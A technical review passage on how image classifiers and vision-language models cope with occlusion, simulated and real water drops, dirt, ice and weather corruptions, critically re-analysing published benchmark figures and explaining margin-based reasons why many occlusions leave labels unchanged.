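In the following table, all coverages are shares of the image. The last column multiplies the NAUC for dots by the clean accuracy.

| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy (%) | NAUC, dots (%) | NAUC, streaks (%) | NAUC, edge (%) | Average accuracy, dots (%) |
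|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-Core ViT-B | 90 million | 70.5 | 47.4 | 44.1 | 68.9 | 33.4 |
| PE-Core ViT-L | 320 million | 81.0 | 60.4 | 62.2 | 78.8 | 48.9 |
| PE-Core ViT-G | 1.88 billion | 88.5 | 71.4 | 69.3 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| CLIPA ViT-L | 304 million | 55.6 | 54.0 | 54.6 | 76.0 | 30.0 |
| CLIPA ViT-G | 1.85 billion | 68.5 | 64.6 | 65.0 | 75.3 | 44.3 |
| CLIPA ViT-L, new last layer | 304 million | 84.0 | 36.0 | 42.5 | 73.9 | 30.2 |
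| CLIPA ViT-L, fully fine-tuned | 304 million | 93.3 | 44.5 | 49.4 | 75.4 | 41.5 |

With both PE-Core and CLIPA, two methods of training CLIP-type models, the largest model had a clearly higher NAUC than the smallest under fine patterns of dots and streaks. Under the advancing edge, larger CLIPA models did no better than smaller ones. However, the larger models also take larger images. Input width rises from 224 pixels to 336 for CLIPA and to 448 for the largest PE-Core model, so the number of parameters alone may not explain the improvement.

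Differences in image size also complicate the comparison of training methods. PE-Core ViT-L's NAUC, averaged over the five patterns, is 6.7 points higher than CLIPA ViT-L's, and Van Woerden and colleagues attribute this to better training. But judging by their names, the PE-Core model uses 336-pixel images and the CLIPA model uses 224-pixel images. PE-Core ViT-L leads CLIPA ViT-H, which also uses 336-pixel images, by only 2.6 points, and the two have the same NAUC under dots. PE-Core ViT-L is only half as large as CLIPA ViT-H, though, so its training may still have helped.

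Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the task, here 16 images per vehicle type. Linear probing is a version that needs less computation because only a new final layer is trained. Linear probing raised clean accuracy from 55.6 to 84.0 per cent (the study's abstract gives 88.0). Average accuracy under dots hardly changed, going from 30.0 to 30.2 per cent, so the fall in NAUC under dots from 54.0 to 36.0 overstates the loss of robustness. The probed model's accuracy starts higher but falls faster as the dots cover more of the image. At 30 per cent coverage, it was less accurate than the original model, at 43.1 per cent compared with 49.1.

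The fully fine-tuned model, in which every layer was adjusted, was at least as accurate as the original model at every coverage of dots. Its normalised area under the curve (NAUC) was lower because the area is divided by accuracy on clean images, which was higher for this model, at 93.3 per cent. Accuracy at the expected coverage is therefore a better guide than NAUC when choosing a model for a camera.

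### Real objects in front of other objects

Grey patterns are easy to control, but they don't show how a classifier copes with occlusions in ordinary scenes. Kassaw and colleagues cut 88,000 pictures of objects in 23 classes from real videos. They measured occlusion as the share of the object that was hidden, in two bands of up to half and more than half. They trained 14 combinations of network and training method, using only pictures of fully visible objects.

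The most accurate of the 14 combinations was Swin, a type of vision transformer, trained with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images. Its accuracy was 89.4 per cent on fully visible objects, 76.0 per cent with up to half the object hidden and 59.7 per cent with more than half hidden. ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, scored 79.3, 65.1 and 46.8 per cent at the same three levels. All 14 combinations lost between 29 and 35 points from fully visible objects to those more than half hidden, so accuracy on fully visible objects predicted accuracy under occlusion well. CompositionalNet, a network designed for occluded objects, was the least accurate at every level.

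Kassaw and colleagues compared Swin with people on a smaller set of sharper, larger pictures. Swin was right 94.0 per cent of the time on fully visible objects, and 83.7 and 77.2 per cent of the time at the two levels of occlusion. It almost matched people on fully visible objects and was 2.5 and 2.8 points behind them at the other two levels. Each level contains only 184 pictures, so each of these two gaps amounts to about five pictures, too few to establish that people are better.

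In the same study, artificial occluders pasted onto pictures of fully visible objects reduced accuracy much less than real ones. With up to half the object hidden, Swin with Mixup scored 76.0 per cent behind real occluders, 88.2 per cent behind black boxes and 86.3 per cent behind pasted objects. With more than half hidden, it scored 59.7, 78.9 and 73.1 per cent. Part of the gap may come from differences between the pictures. An object partly hidden in a real video is often in a crowd, sometimes behind another member of its own class, and may be harder to recognise for other reasons too. Average coverage can also differ between two sets of pictures in the same range of occlusion.

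Artificial occluders that give the wrong accuracy could still rank classifiers correctly, and Kassaw and colleagues conclude that they do. Their statistical test rejects the possibility that the rankings are unrelated, but related rankings can still disagree about a particular network. The standard vision transformer, ViT-B, ranked eighth of 14 when real objects hid up to half of the target, but last with every artificial occluder. The filling also matters. Boxes with a zebra pattern reduced one transformer's accuracy to 35.9 per cent, while black boxes left it at 74.8. An earlier comparison with human vision, *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (2019), had warned that a model can handle constant masks and still fail under real occlusion.

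### Fine patterns compared with human vision

Fine patterns might be harder simply because they destroy more of the information in a picture. Kassaw and colleagues tested this by showing the same kinds of pattern to people. They define the diffuseness of an occluder as the average share of an occluding pixel's neighbours that are unoccluded. On a chequerboard of single pixels, all four direct neighbours of an occluding pixel are unoccluded, so the diffuseness is 1. With squares of 16 × 16 pixels, only pixels along the edges have unoccluded neighbours, so the diffuseness falls to 1/16. Both patterns cover 50 per cent of the picture.

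One experiment compared solid grey boxes with grey lines and grids that hid the same share of the object. At high coverage, Swin was almost as accurate as people when boxes hid the object, but much less accurate than people when lines or grids did. At 70 to 90 per cent coverage, the difference between boxes and the finer patterns was about 9 points. A second experiment repeated a pattern of squares across the whole image, so that it covered about the same share of the image as of the object. Squares of 4 pixels or less lowered Swin's accuracy, relative to people's, more than squares of 8 pixels or more. With 16-pixel squares, there was little difference between Swin and people.

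This supports the result for vehicles with different images and a different network. People could still recognise many of the objects, which shows that the fine patterns left enough information to do so. The human results are rough, however, because five people rated 50 images each per experiment. The second experiment had 15 combinations of size and coverage, so each combination received only about 17 ratings. A later dissertation, *Visual Recognition Models for Scenes of Partial Object Occlusion* (Kassaw, 2025), improved the accuracy of vision transformers on such images by adding inputs that filter out diffuse occlusion, which is further evidence that the networks had not been using all the available information.

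### Road signs behind dirt and ice

As occlusions, dirt and ice on a camera fall between a regular grid and a solid object. In *Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers*, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2023) laid pictures of dirt, rain, ice and condensation over photographs of road signs from three countries. They did not measure how much of the image or the sign was covered, so their results can't be placed on a curve of accuracy against coverage. The task was also fairly easy, because the networks only had to sort signs into eight or nine broad categories.

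The convolutional network MobileNetV2 classified 96 per cent of the Italian signs correctly when the images were clean and 74 per cent with the most harmful of 36 dirt pictures. After training that included dirty images, its lowest accuracy with any of the dirt pictures rose to 96 per cent. Atif and colleagues used the same 36 dirt pictures for training and testing, though on different signs. The network may therefore have learned to ignore those stains, and new ones could still lower its accuracy.

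With one of the four ice pictures, the best network's accuracy on the Italian signs was only 89.4 per cent, even after training on all 13 camera faults in the study. Atif and colleagues explain that some of the ice pictures cover a large part of the sign. The same training brought accuracy with rain close to 100 per cent, but the study had only five rain pictures.

### ImageNet-C and its successors

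For several years, the standard test of robustness to bad weather was ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It applies 15 kinds of alteration, including snow, frost and fog, to photographs in 1,000 classes. Each kind has five severities, which set the strength of the effect and do not correspond to a stated coverage of the image or the object. If E(c, s) is the share of wrong labels under alteration c at severity s, the corruption error of a model is

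CE(c) = Σₛ E_model(c, s) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(c, s)

where AlexNet is a convolutional network from 2012 that serves as the reference. The mean of this ratio over all the alterations, expressed as a percentage, is the overall score. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

Recent large models make far fewer errors than that. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a 7-billion-parameter transformer that learns from images without labels. It reports an ImageNet-C error of 19.6, compared with 30.0 for SigLIP 2, another recent large model. On the scale above, 19.6 would mean about a fifth of AlexNet's errors. The figure combines all kinds of alteration, including noise and image compression, so it doesn't show how well the model handles snow or frost alone.

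Small models still have trouble with severe weather. *Later Is Better* (2026) tested two small transformers that merge or drop some of their patches to save computing time. It used ImageNet-3DCC, a collection related to ImageNet-C that uses the depth of the scene to place its effects. In fog at the highest severity, the two models classified about 39 and 32 per cent of images correctly. As with ImageNet-C, the severity level does not measure how much of the image or object is covered.

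### Vision-language models

Many current systems that interpret images are vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and reply in words. Tousi (2025) suggests that language helps such models infer the hidden parts of an object in a more human-like way. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested eleven of these models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on altered images. The main comparisons cover nine of them, leaving out two that reason step by step before answering. The main test, MMBench, has 869 multiple-choice questions about pictures, so it measures more than the ability to name an object.

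Coverage in this benchmark is measured as a share of the whole image. Randomly placed blocks cover 5, 15 or 25 per cent of it. A central block has a size setting of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, which may describe either its area or the length of its sides relative to the image, so at 0.5 it covers either half or a quarter of the image. At that setting, the central block lowered accuracy by 9.0 points for Molmo2-4B and 5.7 points for Qwen3-VL-30B. Random blocks covering 5 per cent of the image lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for each of two Qwen models.

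Weather effects did less harm than several other alterations. Saxena and colleagues list the five most harmful effects for each of the nine models, and none of the MMBench lists at the highest severity includes fog, frost, snow, rain or spatter. The fifth-largest loss for Qwen3-VL-30B was 5.7 points, so no weather effect can have lowered that model's score by more than that. The snow and rain settings go up to a density of 0.5, but this may not mean that half the image is covered, so the comparison with 50 per cent coverage by opaque dots is uncertain.

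These losses would probably be larger in a pure classification test, because a model can answer some questions without the image. Qwen3-VL-30B answered about 43 per cent correctly that way. Saxena and colleagues therefore also express each loss as a share of the accuracy that the image adds. The image adds 43.6 points for Molmo2-4B, so the central block removed about 21 per cent of that gain.

Stronger alterations did not always reduce accuracy more. In 30 per cent of the pairings of one model with one kind of alteration on MMBench, accuracy fell less at some severity level than at the level below it. The clearest example is glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels as if the viewer were looking through textured glass. Its mildest setting lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, whereas the strongest darkening of the image lowered it by only 1.6. Water on a lens also displaces parts of the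 picture, though usually over a smaller area, so the share of the image it covers may be a poor guide on its own to how much it reduces accuracy.

Saxena and colleagues also used the ImageNet-C formula, with Gemma-3-12B instead of AlexNet as the reference. Their results show a weakness in the formula, which partly measures accuracy on clean images. Qwen3-VL-30B made 63 per cent as many errors as Gemma on clean images, 64.0 per cent as many under weather effects and 64.5 per cent as many under occlusion. Its good score therefore reflects a general advantage over Gemma that weather and occlusion barely changed. Molmo2-4B made 78 per cent as many errors as Gemma on clean images and 85.6 per cent as many under occlusion, so it was more sensitive to occlusion than Gemma even though it made fewer errors overall.

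## How the position of the same drops changes the outcome

An average over many random placements can hide large differences between them. Guesmi and colleagues compared three arrangements of simulated drops on the lens, using a classifier that labelled every clean image correctly. One random arrangement reduced its accuracy to 97 per cent. A second arrangement reduced it to 76 per cent (the caption gives the loss as 23 points, but it should be 24). A third, which a computer search had selected for its harmful effect, reduced it to 40 per cent.

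Guesmi and colleagues do not state how many drops these arrangements contain. In their other tests, accuracy fell to about 40 per cent when a search chose the positions of 40 drops with a radius of 10 pixels, which cover up to a quarter of the image. If the random arrangement had the same number and size of drops, hiding up to a quarter of the image lowered accuracy by only 3 points. But we can't infer the average loss from a single random arrangement.

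### Searching for harmful positions

A program can't try every arrangement, because a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 possible centres for a drop and so more than 10⁷⁵ ways to place 20 identical drops. Following the slope of the classifier's error towards worse positions doesn't work well either. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), which shifted and rotated whole images, reported that the error was too irregular for such methods to find the worst case reliably. Accuracy was also much higher under a random shift or rotation than under the worst one, just as it was higher for random drop positions than for the worst ones.

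Guesmi and colleagues add one drop at a time. For each drop, the program tries random positions in the regions that a saliency map marks as important and keeps the position that lowers accuracy most. This is fast, but it can miss two drops that lower accuracy only together, because it chooses the first drop's position by its effect before adding the second.

They tested VGG-19, a convolutional network from 2014, on ten ImageNet classes, and ResNet-34 on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 classes. The table gives accuracy with drops whose positions were found by search. Coverage is the largest share of the image the drops could cover, assuming they are round, have a radius of 10 and do not overlap.

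| Drops | Coverage, at most (%) | VGG-19 (%) | ResNet-34 (%) | VGG-19, Walker hound (%) | VGG-19, parrot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | not given | not given |
| 10 | 6.3 | 72 | 81 | 43 | 86 |
| 20 | 12.5 | 59 | 69 | 22 | 82 |
| 30 | 18.8 | 46 | 50 | 12 | 68 |
| 40 | 25.0 | 39 | 43 | 4 | 60 |

VGG-19's starting accuracy of 100 per cent presumably means that the test used only images it had labelled correctly, since it normally mislabels about a quarter of ImageNet photographs. The first ten drops lowered its accuracy by 28 percentage points while covering at most 6 per cent of the image. The next three groups of ten lowered it by a further 13, 13 and 7 points.

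The Walker hound was the most vulnerable of the eight classes with published results, and the parrot was the least. Guesmi and colleagues point out that ImageNet has 120 dog breeds, many of which look alike. VGG-19 may therefore score the correct breed only slightly above another, so that losing a little detail could change the label. The published results don't list the wrong labels, so they don't show whether VGG-19 mistook the hounds for other dogs. The search also chose the drops' positions separately for each class, so it may have found a more effective arrangement for hounds than for parrots.

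Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The abstract gives losses of more than 45 points for VGG-19 and more than 40 for ResNet-34 with 20 drops, but the losses in the table are 41 and 31. The table's caption refers to the effect of the drops' radius, but its rows are labelled by the number of drops. The row labels are probably right, because the average over the eight classes is within about 2 points of the overall VGG-19 figure at every number of drops. Another table gives 76 per cent instead of 72 for ten drops of radius 10, so differences of a few points mean little.

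### Position compared with area

When a search chose the positions of ten drops, increasing their radius from 10 to 15 pixels lowered VGG-19's accuracy from 76 to 57 per cent. The ten larger drops cover up to 14.1 per cent of the image, slightly more than 20 drops of radius 10, which lowered VGG-19's accuracy to 59 per cent. ResNet-34's accuracy was also almost the same in both cases, at 70 and 69 per cent. The total area covered therefore seems to matter more than the number of drops, at least at this coverage and when a search chooses the positions.

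At higher coverage, the two networks responded differently to large and small drops. Twenty large drops cover up to 28 per cent of the image, and 40 small ones up to 25 per cent. VGG-19 scored 37 per cent with the large drops and 39 per cent with the small ones, while ResNet-34 scored 55 and 43 per cent. The small drops therefore harmed ResNet-34 more, despite covering slightly less of the image. Position still had the largest effect in these experiments. VGG-19's score fell by 33 points when the number of searched drops rose from ten to 40, whereas the random and searched arrangements differed by 57 points.

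Area was also a poor predictor of lost accuracy in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021), which blurred the faces in ImageNet photographs. The correlation between a category's blurred area and its loss of accuracy was 0.28, so area accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation between categories. However, the average loss was only 0.7 points, and losses that small are hard to predict from any measure.

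### Fixed weather masks

In *fakeWeather*, Marchisio, Caramia and colleagues (2022) laid the fixed rain, snow and hail masks mentioned earlier over 200 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They did not search for harmful positions. Each snowflake is a single near-white pixel, and the rain is made of light grey pixels in small crosses, pairs and lines. The rain mask is densest in the bottom corners, where they had seen drops collect in real photographs.

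The reported success rates count every wrong label, including those that the network gave without a mask. Subtracting the error rate on clean images gives a better estimate of the harm done by the rain mask:

| Network | Wrong without a mask (%) | Wrong with the rain mask (%) | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 25.1 | 72.0 | 46.9 |
| ResNet-32 | 7.7 | 67.0 | 59.3 |
| CapsNet | 20.2 | 36.0 | 15.8 |

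After the subtraction, ResNet-32 lost more accuracy under the rain mask than LeNet-5, a much smaller network, although Marchisio and colleagues call ResNet-32 slightly more robust to it. CapsNet, which groups its units to represent how an object's parts fit together, lost the least under rain and snow, but its error rate under hail was 63 per cent.

In the same study, a fixed snow mask that changes about 150 of the 1,024 pixels misled ResNet-32 on 79.5 per cent of the images. An older method by Su and colleagues, which searches for just five pixels to change, misled it on 79 per cent. This comparison is rough, because the search also chose the colour of each pixel and so had an advantage besides position. The two methods may also count errors differently, since the rate given for the search with one pixel on CapsNet is 19 per cent, which is below that network's error rate on clean images.

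Guesmi and colleagues compared their searched drops with the fixed masks at equal structural similarity, a measure of how closely an altered image resembles the original. The ImageNet classifier mislabelled 65 per cent of the images with the searched drops and 37 per cent with the fixed masks. Here too, the methods differ in more than placement, since one blurs the picture and the other paints over pixels.

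### What a search can say about the worst case

Guesmi and colleagues searched for harmful arrangements of 40 drops and found ones that made VGG-19 mislabel 61 per cent of the images. At most 39 per cent of the images can therefore keep the correct label under every arrangement of 40 such drops. The true share may be much lower, partly because the search tries only a small number of the possible positions.

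The search also applies the same arrangement to all images of a class, whereas the worst case allows a different arrangement for each image. Suppose one arrangement makes a classifier misclassify only the first of two images, and another only the second. Accuracy is then 50 per cent with either arrangement, but worst-case accuracy is zero because each image is misclassified under one of them.

But a search can't show how often rain produces a harmful arrangement. Guesmi and colleagues expect their patterns to be less effective when out of position, which suggests that some harmful arrangements require precise placement and are therefore rare in nature. Measuring accuracy while shifting a pattern a few pixels at a time would test this, but they don't report doing so.

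More recent models are also vulnerable to rain patterns found by search. In *A Semantic Decoupling–Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that physically plausible rain can substantially change how vision-language models interpret an image. Their search varies the lighting and the size and appearance of the drops, so it does not isolate the effect of position.

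### Real drops on a moving pane

Liu and colleagues sprayed small drops of real water on a pane of glass and put the glass between a camera and a computer screen that showed one clean image at a time. For each image, they moved and rotated the glass at random for five seconds while the camera and screen stayed still. The test therefore covered many positions of roughly the same drops.

The rates given earlier (92 per cent for general photographs, 54 per cent for Chinese road signs and 59 per cent for German road signs) are the shares of images with at least one mislabelled frame. Liu and colleagues note that the rate also depends on the size and density of the drops.

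The difference between photographs and signs may have little to do with the drops. The photographs belong to ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while the two sign collections have only 45 and 43 classes. The classifiers also correctly labelled only 76.1 per cent of clean photographs, compared with about 98 per cent of clean signs. If the 92 per cent includes photographs that the classifier mislabelled even without drops, excluding them would lower the rate only to about 89 per cent.

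In several errors, the classifier confused signs with similar meanings. It labelled a sign prohibiting pedestrians and bicycles as one prohibiting only bicycles, with 78.9 per cent confidence. In the other four published examples, its confidence in the wrong label was below 54 per cent, so a system that withheld uncertain answers could have avoided some of these errors.

### From a five-second video to one photograph

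The 92 per cent is not the chance that a classifier misreads a photograph taken in the rain. A photograph is one frame, whereas each video gave the drops many chances to cause an error. If every frame has the same chance p of an error, and the n frames are independent, the chance of at least one error is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Liu and colleagues give no frame rate. At an assumed 30 frames per second, a five-second video has 150 frames. If errors in different frames are independent, an error chance of only 1.7 per cent per frame is enough to make P, the chance of at least one error in the video, 92 per cent.

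Drops move only a little between frames, so real frames are not independent. One way to allow for this is to treat the video as a smaller number of independent views. The table gives the chance of error per view that would produce each of the three results.

| Independent views in the video | General photographs (%) | Chinese signs (%) | German signs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
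| 30 | 8.1 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 15 | 15.5 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 39.7 | 14.4 | 16.3 |
| 1 | 92.0 | 54.0 | 59.0 |

The calculation also assumes that all images are equally vulnerable. If some are much easier to misclassify than others, the average chance of error per view must be higher than the table shows, because each image counts only once, however many of its views are misclassified.

If we assume nothing about whether errors in different frames are independent, the published result allows an error rate per frame anywhere from 0.6 to 92 per cent. The rate is 0.6 per cent if 92 of 100 videos each have exactly one wrong frame out of 150, and 92 per cent if every frame in those 92 videos is wrong. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point with two sets of videos that have equal accuracy per frame but very different results when a single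 wrong frame makes the whole video count as a failure.

Shankar and colleagues measured how much this way of counting matters in ordinary videos without added drops. For each of 1,109 videos, they took a central frame and up to 20 neighbours within about 0.3 seconds, and had people confirm that the frames looked alike. ResNet-50 labelled the central frame correctly in 67.5 per cent of the videos, but every frame in the group in only 52.5 per cent. For VGG-19, the figures were 63.2 and 45.4 per cent. An earlier study by Gu and colleagues tested one frame at a fixed distance instead of the worst in the group, and found a loss of only about 3 per cent. Shankar and colleagues attribute their larger loss mainly to the way of counting.

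Counting videos with at least one error can also make an improvement look smaller than it is. After Liu and colleagues trained the classifiers on images with simulated drops, the rate for general photographs fell from 92 to 69 per cent. If each video had 150 independent frames, the chance of an error per frame would have fallen by about half, from 1.7 to 0.8 per cent. The rates for signs fell to 27 and 37 per cent, which would also mean that errors per frame fell by about half or more.

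### Errors caused by photographing a screen

Some of the errors may have come from the screen instead of the water. *Mitigating S-RAHA* (2026) describes wavy patterns, called moiré, that appear when the pixel grids of a display and a camera interfere. Its program for detecting photographs of screens distinguished rephotographed images from originals in 445 of 450 tests. A network can therefore detect the traces of a screen, but this doesn't establish that those traces change how a classifier labels an object.

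Liu and colleagues report accuracy on clean images, but not on the same screen filmed without drops. An experiment with printed pictures suggests that this omission could matter. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, printed 20 ImageNet photographs and photographed the prints under five levels of light, with no drops. With automatic exposure, the average accuracy of 12 model configurations was 53.9 per cent for small prints, mostly about 2 cm wide, and 86.3 per cent for prints 13 cm wide. Zooming in raised these figures to 60.9 and 87.6 per cent.

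Exposure settings also made a large difference. For the large prints with zoom, accuracy averaged 58.9 per cent over 27 manual settings, compared with 87.6 per cent with automatic exposure. These results can't be used to correct the 92 per cent figure, because the experiment used only 20 images and because a bright screen that fills the picture might cause far fewer errors than a small print. But they show that rephotographing an image can cause many errors even without water.

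A suitable control would film the same screen for five seconds through a dry pane moved in the same way. It would have to count images with at least one misclassified frame, as the test with drops did, because the screen could cause an error in any frame of a video, whereas a single dry photograph has only one. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) shows that controlled photography of a screen is practical on a large scale. Its test set has 64,000 photographs of 1,000 displayed images, taken under fixed combinations of lighting and camera settings.

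The classifier misread 54 per cent of the Chinese signs with the wet pane. If it had misread 20 per cent with the dry pane, at least 34 per cent of the signs would have been misread only with the wet one. Recording the share of wrong frames with each pane, as well as the share of videos with an error, would also show how much the drops increase the chance of misreading a single photograph.

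## Why many occlusions leave the label unchanged

### Evidence on a grid

A label survives an occlusion as long as the margin stays above zero. For many convolutional networks, the last step makes it easy to see how the margin depends on different parts of the image. ResNet-50, for example, reduces a 224 × 224 image to a grid of 7 × 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of features, which are numbers recording how strongly certain patterns are present. The network averages the lists over all 49 cells and computes each class score as a weighted sum of the averages. If hᵢ is the feature list of cell i, and wₚ and wᵣ are the weights of the predicted class and its nearest rival, then

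margin = (1/49) · Σᵢ (wₚ − wᵣ)·hᵢ

plus a constant that is the same for every image. Each cell therefore adds its own contribution to the margin.

Without the constant and the division by 49, if each cell contributes 2 units towards the predicted class over its rival, the total margin is 98 units. Blanking 12 cells leaves 74 units, so the label holds, as it would even with 48 cells blank. If five cells instead carry all 98 units and the other 44 contribute nothing, covering those five, about a tenth of the grid, removes the whole margin.

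Random tests would rarely reveal this difference. Twelve randomly chosen cells contain 24 units on average for both networks, and the chance that they include all five important cells is about 1 in 2,400. The two networks have almost the same average-case robustness, although blanking five cells can eliminate one network's margin, while eliminating the other's requires blanking 49.

Usually some cells also favour the rival. If the five important cells contribute 30 units each and the others −52 in total, the margin is again 98, but covering four of the five lowers it to −22. The label then changes even though one important cell is still visible. Covering cells that favour the rival increases the margin. A full calculation has to include every other class, because the class ranked third on the clean image may become the nearest rival.

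### Where the grid is too simple

The sum over cells is exact for the network's last step, but a drop covers pixels, and one drop can change many cells because neighbouring cells depend on overlapping parts of the image. The layers before the last step also combine features in ways that a sum can't describe. Suppose a cell contributes 10 units only if both a wheel and a window are visible. Covering either one removes 10 units, but covering both also removes 10, not 20.

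Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, measured how much the stage of processing matters. They set a random share of the features to zero at one point inside ResNet-50 and recorded its accuracy on ImageNet:

| Where they removed features | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first block of layers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
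| Before the second block | 45.1 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| Before the third block | 69.2 | 28.4 | 0.5 |
| Before the fourth block | 74.0 | 64.1 | 19.0 |
| Before the final averaging | 75.7 | 75.2 | 73.6 |

Just before the averaging, the network could lose three quarters of its features with little effect. A random loss lowers all the class scores by about the same proportion, so their order mostly stays the same. The label could still depend on five important cells, since a random choice would seldom remove all of them. Before the first block, losing a quarter of the features reduced accuracy to chance. A drop on the lens acts before any of these stages, but it covers a few compact areas, whereas random zeros disturb the filters everywhere. The top row therefore overstates the harm a single drop would do.

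### What makes a drop harmless

Many drops miss the parts of the image that the classifier relies on. In the example with five important cells, a drop that blanks one random cell misses all five 90 per cent of the time. Even when a drop covers part of the object, the label may stay the same if the object has repeated features. For example, a network that responds to each of a bus's several windows and wheels can lose one and still have a positive margin.

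A drop may also leave some of the evidence under it intact. Strong blur turns fine stripes with the values 0.2 and 0.8 into an even grey of 0.5. A filter that detects the stripes then gives no output, but one that measures average brightness gives the same output as before. A slightly blurred sign likewise keeps its red border and round outline. If such a drop lowers the contribution of each affected cell from 2 units to 1.2, then covering 12 cells lowers the total by 9.6 units instead of 24. A thick drop that shows bright sky in front of a dark car wouldn't preserve the evidence in this way.

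The last source of tolerance is the list of classes. A loss of 24 units changes the label if the nearest rival is 10 units behind, but not if it is 98 behind. A label that survives an occlusion also survives when other classes are removed from the list, because the predicted class still has the highest score among those that remain. The same network therefore tolerates at least as many occlusions when it only has to tell buses from parrots as when it also has to tell buses from trams. Applying the same drops to the same images with different lists of classes would show how much this matters, for instance for the Walker hounds mentioned earlier.

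### Removing patches from an image

Naseer and colleagues also divided each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images into a 14 × 14 grid of squares, the same patches that the transformers use, and blacked out some of them. With half the squares blacked out at random, the transformer DeiT-S classified about 70 per cent of the images correctly, while ResNet-50, which is similar in size, managed only 0.1 per cent. The accuracy of a larger transformer, DeiT-B, fell from 81.7 per cent on clean images to 75.5 per cent with half the squares missing and 37 per cent with 90 per cent missing.

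ResNet-50's result is surprising because, in the table above, its accuracy stayed at 75.2 per cent when it lost half its final features. Missing evidence is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. The black squares probably also disturbed the earlier layers, partly by adding misleading edges.

Naseer and colleagues compared the final features for clean images and for images with half the squares missing. The correlation was 0.77 for DeiT-B and 0.13 for ResNet-50. They attribute the transformers' advantage to attention, because the later layers gave most of their weight to the parts still visible.

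A simplified calculation shows how moving attention away from blocked patches can protect a label. *CODI* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a single attention step as a weighted average, z = Σⱼ πⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is the information from patch j and the weights πⱼ add up to 1. Suppose five patches together have 80 per cent of the weight and each provides 10 units of evidence for the label, while the remaining patches share 20 per cent of the weight and provide 3 units each. The margin is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.6. If the five patches go blank and the weights stay the same, the margin falls to 0.6. If all their weight moves to the other patches, the margin is 3. The shift only helps when the other patches favour the same class.

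Dai and colleagues found that DINOv2-style models, which learn from images without labels, gave high attention weights to a few patches, such as an animal's eyes and mouth. They changed the training so that the model also had to predict some information about the whole image at every hidden patch. When they masked the patches with the highest weights, the new model recognised more images than the original, which suggests its evidence was less concentrated. But a high weight doesn't prove that a patch supports the label, because eyes and a mouth might be equally good evidence for a cat and a dog.

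Drops don't follow a network's patch grid, so the experiment with squares may overstate how robust transformers are to them. Naseer and colleagues tested this by shifting the squares and found a similar overall pattern, although the largest model, ViT-L, lost much more accuracy than before. With a coarser grid of 4 × 4 squares, the gap between transformers and ResNet-50 became much smaller. A few large drops are more like these coarse squares than like small scattered ones.

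Robustness to occlusion depends on training as well as architecture. *TransMix* (2021) trained DeiT-S on mixtures of two images and reported higher accuracy at every level of patch removal, with the largest gains when more than 70 per cent of the image was missing. *MixPro* (2023) mixed images differently and reported a further improvement. The architecture was the same each time, so the difference must come from what the network learned.

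More recent tests show that accuracy on clean images is a poor measure of this redundancy. *Growing to See* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026) compared two transformers that had learned by reconstructing hidden parts of images. The first had its full depth from the start, while the second began with four layers and gained more during training. On clean images, the first was 78.8 per cent accurate and the second 79.7 per cent. With half the patches masked at random, accuracy fell to roughly 41 per cent for the first and 60 per cent for the second, or about 52 and 75 per cent of their clean accuracy. Models trained with the DINOv3 recipe kept most of their accuracy under moderate masking and lost it sharply only at the highest levels.

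### Small parts that are enough

Another way to study redundancy is to look for the smallest part of an image that keeps the label. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, call this a sufficient input subset. It is a minimal set of pixels S for which

f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

where f_c is the classifier's probability for class c, x_S is the image with an average value in place of every pixel outside S, and τ is a chosen threshold. To find such a set, their program repeatedly masks the pixel whose loss lowers the probability least. For larger images, it estimates the effect of all the pixels at once and masks many at a time.

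On CIFAR-10, the networks needed on average less than 5 per cent of the pixels, about 50 out of 1,024, to keep a confidence of 99 per cent. Carter and colleagues also kept exactly 5 per cent of every test image and measured accuracy:

| Network | Full image (%) | Selected 5% of pixels (%) | Random 5% of pixels (%) | Random 5%, after training on such images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 50.3 |
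| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 53.7 |

A search chose which pixels to keep for the third column, so those results don't show that these networks tolerate 95 per cent coverage. With random pixels, the networks did no better than guessing among the ten classes. But the last column shows that random pixels contain a good deal of information, probably about colours and the rough layout, that a network can learn to use.

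A small sufficient subset also doesn't show how many different occlusions leave the label unchanged. In the even grid from the beginning of this section, any ten cells are enough for a margin of 20. In the concentrated grid, two cells are enough, but only if they are among the important five. The concentrated grid therefore has the smaller sufficient subset even though it is more fragile. One image can have several sufficient subsets. On CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues' two search methods found sufficient sets of pixels in different places.

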